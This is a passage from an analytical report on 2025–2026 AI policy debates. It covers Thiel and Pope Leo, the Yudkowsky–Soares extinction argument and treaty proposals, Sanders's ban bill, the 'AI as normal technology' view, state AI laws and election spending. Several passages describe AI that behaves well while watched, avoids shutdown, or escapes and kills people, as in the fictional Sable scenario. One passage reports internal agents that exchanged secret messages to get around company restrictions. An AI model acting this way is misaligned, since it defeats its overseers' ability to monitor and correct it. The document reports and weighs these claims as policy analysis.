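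Thiel calls "peace and safety" the Antichrist's slogan, but the phrase comes from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, which does not mention an Antichrist. Paul writes there that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying this. These people are usually read as complacent about danger. That description fits people who dismiss warnings about AI at least as well as people who issue them.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

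In March 2026, Thiel took his lectures to Rome. Catholic universities at first associated with the event later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) describes an essay in which Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on technology, called Thiel a heretic. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (e-flux, 2026) reports that Benanti also compared the lecture plan to a "theological regime change". These objections from people around the Vatican were to Thiel's theology and politics, and they don't settle whether fear of AI could produce a dangerous concentration of power.

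Pope Leo XIV addressed AI itself two months later in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the conditions of industrial workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The letter came out on 25 May and has 245 numbered points in five chapters. LaPresse (2026) quotes Leo's warning of "new forms of dehumanisation" and his insistence that no machine can replace human beings.

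Leo writes that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of those who design, finance, regulate and use it, according to a summary reposted by the Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’*. ChinaTechNews.com's *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that the pope called for tighter international rules, wanted AI to be "disarmed", and said that a small group should not control it. The pope thinks international rules can limit concentrated power, but Thiel, who has a similar worry about centralization, expects them to concentrate it further.

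The Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which is meant to guard against centralized power, holds that the smallest body able to solve a problem should deal with it. When Robinson raised it in 2024, Thiel answered that people who treat a danger as absolute will always want the highest level of government to handle it, since no one will leave control of nuclear weapons to the city of Palo Alto. That is true of nuclear weapons, but not necessarily of everything else. Countries could agree on inspections of the largest data centers and leave schools, hospitals and courts to decide how they use AI. Thiel also fears any union between religious and political power, and he told his San Francisco audience that he worried about Vance being "too close to the Pope".

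In an unrecorded session with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, Thiel said that Pope Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", according to The News International's *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (2026). The audience laughed, and Thiel evidently meant to provoke. He reasoned that Americans might listen to the pope while China would not, so the pope's advice would slow only the United States. *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was still making the point in September.

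The claim that Beijing will ignore any international rule on AI fits awkwardly with Thiel's warnings about a one-world state. Rules that China ignores are unlikely to grow into a government that controls the whole planet. They could grow that far only if China accepted them, and then they would not slow only the United States. Thiel could reconcile the two claims by arguing that a restrained America would leave China free to conquer the world and build the one-world state. That fear is coherent, but it concerns one-sided restraint. A treaty that let each country inspect the other's data centers would address it, as long as the inspectors had no power over anything else.

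## The case for banning superintelligence and the view of AI as normal technology

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so governments must stop anybody from making one. Their proposed treaty is the one that gives Peter Thiel most reason to worry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who distrust estimates of extinction risk, reject both the forecast and the proposed ban.

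### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers write a program that trains a chatbot, rather than writing the chatbot's behavior line by line. The program shows the model an example, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts each of the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have made the output slightly less wrong. After an enormous number of repetitions the model works, but nobody can look at the numbers and explain everything it does. In the book's phrase, AI is grown, not crafted. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, no line of code had caused the threats, so engineers could not stop them by deleting one. Few people in the field dispute this part of the argument, though researchers have learned to identify some of what goes on inside a model.

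Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system made this way will want things its makers never intended. Training rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior during training. Those goals lead to different behavior once the system has new options. The book's main example is evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes. Humans came to like sweet food and sex because these led to surviving children, but they now use artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI trained to please its users might likewise end up wanting something that only resembled pleased users.

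The analogy between evolution and AI training is imperfect because AI developers can inspect their results and try again. Dog breeders do the same, and they have shaped their animals' temperaments fairly well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that testing has limits, because a capable system that wants to be released will behave well while it thinks its developers are watching. Their argument does not require malice, since a system could harm people as a side effect of pursuing another goal, much as people destroy an anthill by paving over it. Companies train AI to finish long, difficult tasks, which favors systems that find ways around obstacles, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off.

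Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence. Someone who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. A superintelligence could copy itself, think much faster than people, break into computers, and pay or deceive humans into doing physical work for it. The middle chapters follow a fictional AI called Sable that escapes from its company and eventually releases an engineered disease, though Yudkowsky and Soares offer this only as an illustration. They assume that a mind can be far better than human minds at the things that decide conflicts, and that it could quickly turn this ability into control of the physical world. Chess is poor evidence for the second assumption, because a chess program starts every game with as many pieces as its opponent.

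The final argument is that there is no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but researchers can test an alignment method only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the method then has to work on the first system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can repair after it leaves. The comparison holds if AI becomes lethal fairly suddenly, or if strong systems fail in ways that weak ones don't. If AI improves gradually and strong systems fail in similar ways to weak ones, developers will have many chances to learn.

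The conclusion requires the last three steps all to be true. If each has an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all three is 51 percent. At 30 percent each, it is about 3 percent. Yudkowsky has warned against multiplying probabilities this way, because people tend to set each one too low. But the near certainty implied by the book's title requires near certainty about each step. MIRI's later *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal is milder, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome". The institute also argues that governments would need to respond even if the chance of extinction were only 10 percent.

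### A limit on chips

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to put all powerful AI chips where international inspectors can monitor them, so that no one can build superintelligence. Their book suggests that no one outside this system be allowed more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods, because such methods let people do more with fewer chips. If a country kept building a forbidden data center after repeated warnings, they think other countries should be ready to destroy the data center, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they call an illustration by people who are not experts in international law.

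MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gave a more detailed version in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and stopped dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's AI applications. Since the two countries don't trust each other, inspectors would track chips and check how their owners use them. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a registered, monitored facility.

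These limits support each other. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster just under the limit could not easily produce a forbidden model. But if better training methods achieved the same result with a tenth of the operations, the same cluster could produce an equivalent model in six months. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, although research is much harder to inspect. A government that polices what computer scientists may study also comes closer to the state Thiel fears than one that counts chips. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

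### From a statement to a bill

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, dated 22 September 2025 and launched a month later, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and the institute later counted 134,015 signatories.

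*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters of a ban on superintelligence, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the public generally agreed with them in a poll the institute released at the same time. Of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

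The 64 percent combines people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions with people who would never accept it. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering, whereas a real ban might mean slower medical research or a lead for China. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Because the field of AI is so divided, the choice of judge could determine whether the ban lasted five years or forever.

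Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He had separately proposed a halt to new data centers in March.

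*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

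| Rule or model | Training operations |
|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed ban | above 10²⁴ |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | 10²⁵ or more |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53 | above 10²⁶ |

A model that Meta gave away in 2024 was thus already well over both proposed limits.

The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities, which would have banned human-level AI. The bill covers only systems that exceed human abilities, but leaves unclear which humans it means. This matters because AI beats the average adult at many written tasks, while a system that beats the best expert at nearly everything would be very different.

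The proposed ban's early-warning signs may also be too broad. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions. Most chatbots can write a convincing lie on request, so unless regulators read "deceive" more narrowly, the ban could cover products that millions of people already use.

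People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The claim that developers would go to jail, which was false when made about SB 1047, would be true of this bill.

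Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Associated Press thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

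An American ban would not be enough by Yudkowsky and Soares's own reasoning, because they think it makes no difference who builds superintelligence. The bill directs the new department to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause could begin before any were reached. Sanders told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Ronald Reagan had been able to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Under their 1987 treaty, both countries destroyed a whole class of missiles with inspectors present, but Reagan had not disarmed first. Sanders says "You hit the brakes" in dismissing milder proposals to slow AI down.

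### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development and, in one of two endings, exterminates humanity. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and through the same slow process.

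A new ability has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to rebuild them around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that nearly a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried them on any given day. American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

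Slow adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about jobs and growth better than it supports their view of extinction risk. A hospital can decline to buy an AI system, but an AI that escaped from a laboratory could act without the hospital's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor address this danger by distinguishing a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is how far it can change the world. They think humans are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, including AI, and much less because of their brains. Society can therefore let AI become very capable while withholding power from it, by limiting its access to money, machinery and the authority to act.

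This is why they gave recursive self-improvement little attention in the original essay. An AI that rewrote its own code would become better at many tasks, but it could not change a bank's rules or supply its own laboratory. They also doubt that AI can greatly exceed human ability at some of the most important tasks. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

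Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, disputed these claims in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He pointed out that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were talking about people with modern training and tools, and that elections may be too random for more intelligence to help. Their answer is plausible for elections but less reassuring about hacking or designing a virus, where there is no similar reason to expect a limit near the human level.

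The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it. A bank doesn't need to know that each clerk is honest if it limits what every clerk can do, checks the accounts and requires two signatures for large transfers. Developers can similarly restrict an AI system's permissions, monitor its actions and keep a way to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this did not seem "particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthrough. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the bank's methods work because the clerks are no cleverer than the auditors.

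### Resilience, and how a ban could raise the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of bans, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples are fixing software flaws faster, screening orders for dangerous DNA, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers. Many of these defenses work whether or not the attacker uses AI. They can also use information that a model lacks. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the request comes from a salesperson or a swindler, but an email provider can detect that the same message went to a million strangers. The argument doesn't oppose regulation in general, and a review in Jotwell notes that it leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

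"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, its term for policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licenses, limits on open models and controls on chips. Because knowledge of how to train AI is widespread and costs keep falling, such controls would have to become stricter every year. The few companies or governments allowed to build advanced AI would face less competition and gain more power over everyone else, possibly the kind of control that these policies are meant to keep from a superintelligence. If most of the world depended on two or three models, a flaw in one of them could cause failures everywhere at once. Outside researchers would have fewer models to study, and defenders would get less practice.

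This objection applies better to some proposals than to others. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, chartered companies would resume building advanced AI after the pause, while their smaller rivals might never get a charter. MIRI's treaty would stop the larger companies from building stronger models too, but it would shift power to governments and inspectors, which is Thiel's worry about global enforcement. Having no controls may also concentrate power, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

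The choice also depends on how well a ban would work. Suppose, as a made-up example, that if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the chance of extinction is 90 percent and a ban would cut it to 30, while if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the ban would add 2 percentage points to the risk of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. Anyone who gave Yudkowsky and Soares more than about a 3 percent chance of being right should then support the ban. But if the ban were so widely evaded that it cut the risk of extinction only from 90 percent to 80, and it added 10 points to the risk of tyranny, they would need a better than even chance of being right. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can supply these numbers, and the example also omits the benefits that a ban would give up. Still, it shows that the claim that extinction would be worse than anything else isn't enough to justify a ban.

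### Pinker against Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker joined the argument in the autumn of 2026. After some of Pinker's social media posts, Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined on 26 September in an open letter in the magazine Quillette, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. On 23 November he published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

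Pinker begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI quietly spreads biological weapons through the world's cities and then triggers them. He finds it incredible, and adds that *AI 2027* named 2027, then about six weeks away, as the single most likely year. But 2027 was the most likely year for AI as capable as humans, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. Alexander is a more moderate opponent than Yudkowsky, and Pinker cites him as putting the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

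Pinker was already doubtful in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which humans got from evolution. Andreessen later argued much the same. Pinker also thought it contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to take over the world but too foolish to understand a simple instruction. Neither point rebuts Yudkowsky and Soares, who think an AI would seek control even without a wish to dominate, and could understand exactly what people meant without caring about it.

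Pinker made better arguments in the same book. He pointed out that knowledge comes from experiments as well as thought, and that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and it makes a takeover within days or weeks less likely. He also trusted engineers to test a system before giving it control of anything important. Engineers generally do this with bridges and elevators, but AI companies have since given their systems much more freedom than he expected.

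### Where the two views part

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody fully understands how large models work. They disagree about whether AI can become far more capable than people, whether capability brings power, whether people can control a system that isn't aligned, and whether the world would survive the first serious AI failure. A year of rapid progress has affected some of these questions more than others.

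Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, wrote in 2025 that AI research was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led, under human supervision, 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to an AI differs from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release products only moderately faster. Anthropic's chart also showed none of the work at the highest level of automation.

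The reply is a good reason not to infer an intelligence explosion from one chart. But its claim is weaker than the one from 2025. It is only that the remaining human work will set the pace of AI research, even though AI may do most of the tasks. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, makes the much stronger claim that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence at all and are many innovations short of it. Progress in 2026 has made Newport's position harder to defend, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument never depended on AI ceasing to improve. At the other extreme, the commentator Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, though he adds that they might not.

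The link between capability and power is still mostly untested. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates three forecasts that people often combine: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then quickly transform the world. Each forecast predicts both a direction and a speed. The events of 2026 support the view that AI is moving toward automating AI research, but they are little evidence of how quickly superintelligence would transform the world. Someone can therefore be impressed by every new model and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long hospitals and courts will take to change.

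Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control has held up worst. They wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. When AI agents inside OpenAI reached the internet in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 of them exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, according to Sanders's office. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. No customer had deployed these agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running agents inside a company is a form of deployment, and that tighter permissions and better monitoring would have stopped them. That may be true, but if control is not particularly hard, it is difficult to explain why one of the richest and most experienced developers failed at it.

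The same incident counts against Yudkowsky and Soares on another point. The agents broke out and everyone survived, so developers can study a failure of control without dying from it, and legislators can respond. Yudkowsky and Soares would say these systems were too weak to be the real test. That fits their theory, but it also means no failure the world survives could count against it. Their case would be stronger if they said in advance which lessons from weaker systems they expect to stop applying, and at what level of ability.

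Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their position in some respects. A footnote in their 2025 guide admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan made this a condition of the framework, defending it "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) to study the prospects of self-improvement and the obstacles to using AI. They call AI "transformative", count alignment among the defenses, and say that resilience is the most neglected of them.

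The two sides have moved closer on one point of policy. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the *AI 2027* authors in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. All five agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan has since gone further. He thinks people can stay in control if they can oversee the work at enough points, but that this could break down if AI developed its own successors in a closed loop. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or training compute. Yudkowsky and Soares would want such a rule too, though they would find it far too narrow. To enforce it, regulators would need to see how AI companies use their own models before release, and limiting the size of training runs would not give them that information.

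## The fight over state AI laws and the 2026 elections

While Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. States have written most of the binding American rules on AI because Congress has passed no general law on the subject. Through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, accelerationists could defeat those rules with a single act of Congress instead of having to fight them in fifty state legislatures.

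### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the Senate's version, released on 5 June, tied the moratorium to $500 million in new federal money for broadband. Microsoft and Meta made the measure their top priority, and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

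Backers of the moratorium mainly warned that differing state laws would complicate compliance and leave companies less able to innovate, according to a summary of their case by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The handful of Republicans who broke with their party warned of deepfakes, lost jobs and an attack on states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). The law blog Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

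Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about children's safety online, agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed within days. Blackburn and Cantwell then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed.

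Extinction played almost no part in the debate. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest when she said she would have voted against the House bill if she had noticed the moratorium in it, because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Critics focused on present harms and advocates of caution both wanted the moratorium removed, and together they formed the alliance that Arnold and Toner had recommended a year earlier. They won by talking about children and faked voices, but the vote also protected state laws on catastrophic risks, including SB 53, which California passed that September.

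### The December 2025 order

President Trump tried again without Congress on 11 December, when he signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He warned that "50 different regulatory regimes" would burden companies, especially startups, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. He also said the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", which its companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome rules.

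A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and withholding federal funds. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband funding, and federal agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, and a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily preempt some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

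The order does not discuss catastrophic risk, but it left state laws on the subject open to challenge. The advisers' bill had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI, and other topics could be added later. Laws about mass casualties or loss of control are not on that list. The Commerce Department also had to look for laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 mainly requires disclosure.

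### New York, Illinois and the patchwork

About a week after Trump signed the order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a November 2026 summary in the trade publication The Paypers, they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The state has already opened registration for these companies.

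In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers that takes effect at the same time as New York's. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028. An audit requirement was one of the stronger parts of SB 1047 and is missing from SB 53.

These laws differ, but a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. For example, a developer meets both states' deadlines if it reports every incident within New York's 72 hours, and within California's 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. The audits will cost money, but the laws exempt the startups mentioned in Trump's order, and New York's largest fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

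The patchwork objection is stronger against other state AI laws. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. Some apply to small businesses that merely use AI, for example to screen job applicants. Following the strictest rule also works only when the rules don't conflict. If one state required a model to correct for bias and another forbade any change to its outputs, no single product could satisfy both. And because a company usually sells one product nationwide, voters in California and New York can end up setting rules for people in Texas.

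All of this supports a single national standard, but the moratorium would have suspended state rules for ten years without replacing them. The trade group TechNet did say a pause would help Congress write a framework. Still, anyone who thinks a catastrophe is a serious possibility within those ten years has good reason to oppose such a moratorium.

### Two networks of donors

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, supporters of lighter regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s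 Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* adds Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, to that list. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Leading the Future says it exists to fight rules that would hold back innovation, delay AI's benefits or give China "global AI superiority". In practice, it wants a national framework instead of state laws. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Public First, the rival network, wants states to keep their authority, whistleblowers to be protected and companies that build advanced AI to make advance disclosures.

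Much of Public First's support comes from Anthropic and its staff. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections. Even with that condition, Anthropic's gift can indirectly help fund campaigns, because paying for the nonprofit's other work leaves it free to spend other donors' money on them. Public First Action transferred nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's critics regard its support for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture, a charge the next section discusses.

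The industry's side raised far more money but at first spent less. By late June, groups that favor safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that favor faster innovation had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

### The contest over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending, or 42 percent, on one Democratic primary, by Sledge's count. In that race, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan, whose total is slightly higher than Sledge's.

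The new industry super PACs attacked Bores to set an example. Sledge explains that they copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules. If a legislator loses a promising career over writing a state AI law, legislators elsewhere may decide not to write one.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, but the result is poor evidence that the effort to punish him worked. AI money supporting Bores was nearly double the AI money opposing him, and Lasher had the backing of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and supported AI rules. Public First spent even more on the losing side. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that future candidates would be afraid to support AI safety. Illinois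 adopted SB 315 a month later.

Both networks still had high win rates. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to compete. Every candidate Public First had supported had won except Bores. But a group that backs only candidates with a 95 percent chance of winning should expect about 25 victories in 26 races even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future's record shows that it could identify likely winners, but not that its support helped them win.

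### What the advertisements left out

NBC News found that the first advertisements from both networks, in Texas and North Carolina, did not mention artificial intelligence. In New York, a Leading the Future advertisement attacked Bores for working at Palantir, over the company's contracts with the immigration agency ICE, although a founder of Palantir was among the network's donors. Bores said in his concession speech that he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI".

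Outside the campaign, the donors describe the stakes very differently. Andreessen has written that slowing AI amounts to murder. Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Brockman was one of Sam Altman's two coauthors on the OpenAI post that proposed international inspections for superintelligence projects. So at least one large accelerationist donor has publicly taken extreme risk seriously, and the two networks' donors disagree less about whether AI could be dangerous than the campaign suggests.

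The networks' silence about AI in their advertisements has a simpler explanation than hypocrisy. An advertisement has to move voters, and most voters choose between candidates on other subjects. The message about AI was for legislators, who would know which group had paid and why, whatever the advertisement said. Neither network put its argument about catastrophe to the public, so the elections can't show which argument the public accepts.

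One exception was in the Kansas Senate race, where the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit", according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The advertisement supported a Republican, who lost. Even this advertisement presented regulation as a power grab by the left, and did not argue that delaying AI would lead to deaths or let China win.

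### The November results

By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which Sledge attributes to growing public anger about data centers and jobs. White's tracker, which Stan cites, puts spending by AI super PACs over the whole election cycle at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The results in the races where the networks took a risk were mixed at best:

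| General election | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
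| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Public First overstated the significance of the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans supported by either network lost. Since the industry's groups had put more money into Republicans than Democrats, they would have done badly in a Democratic year whatever voters thought about AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds the same pattern in the combined spending of the cryptocurrency and AI industries, which backed winners in safe races but in competitive races spent most of their money supporting candidates who lost.

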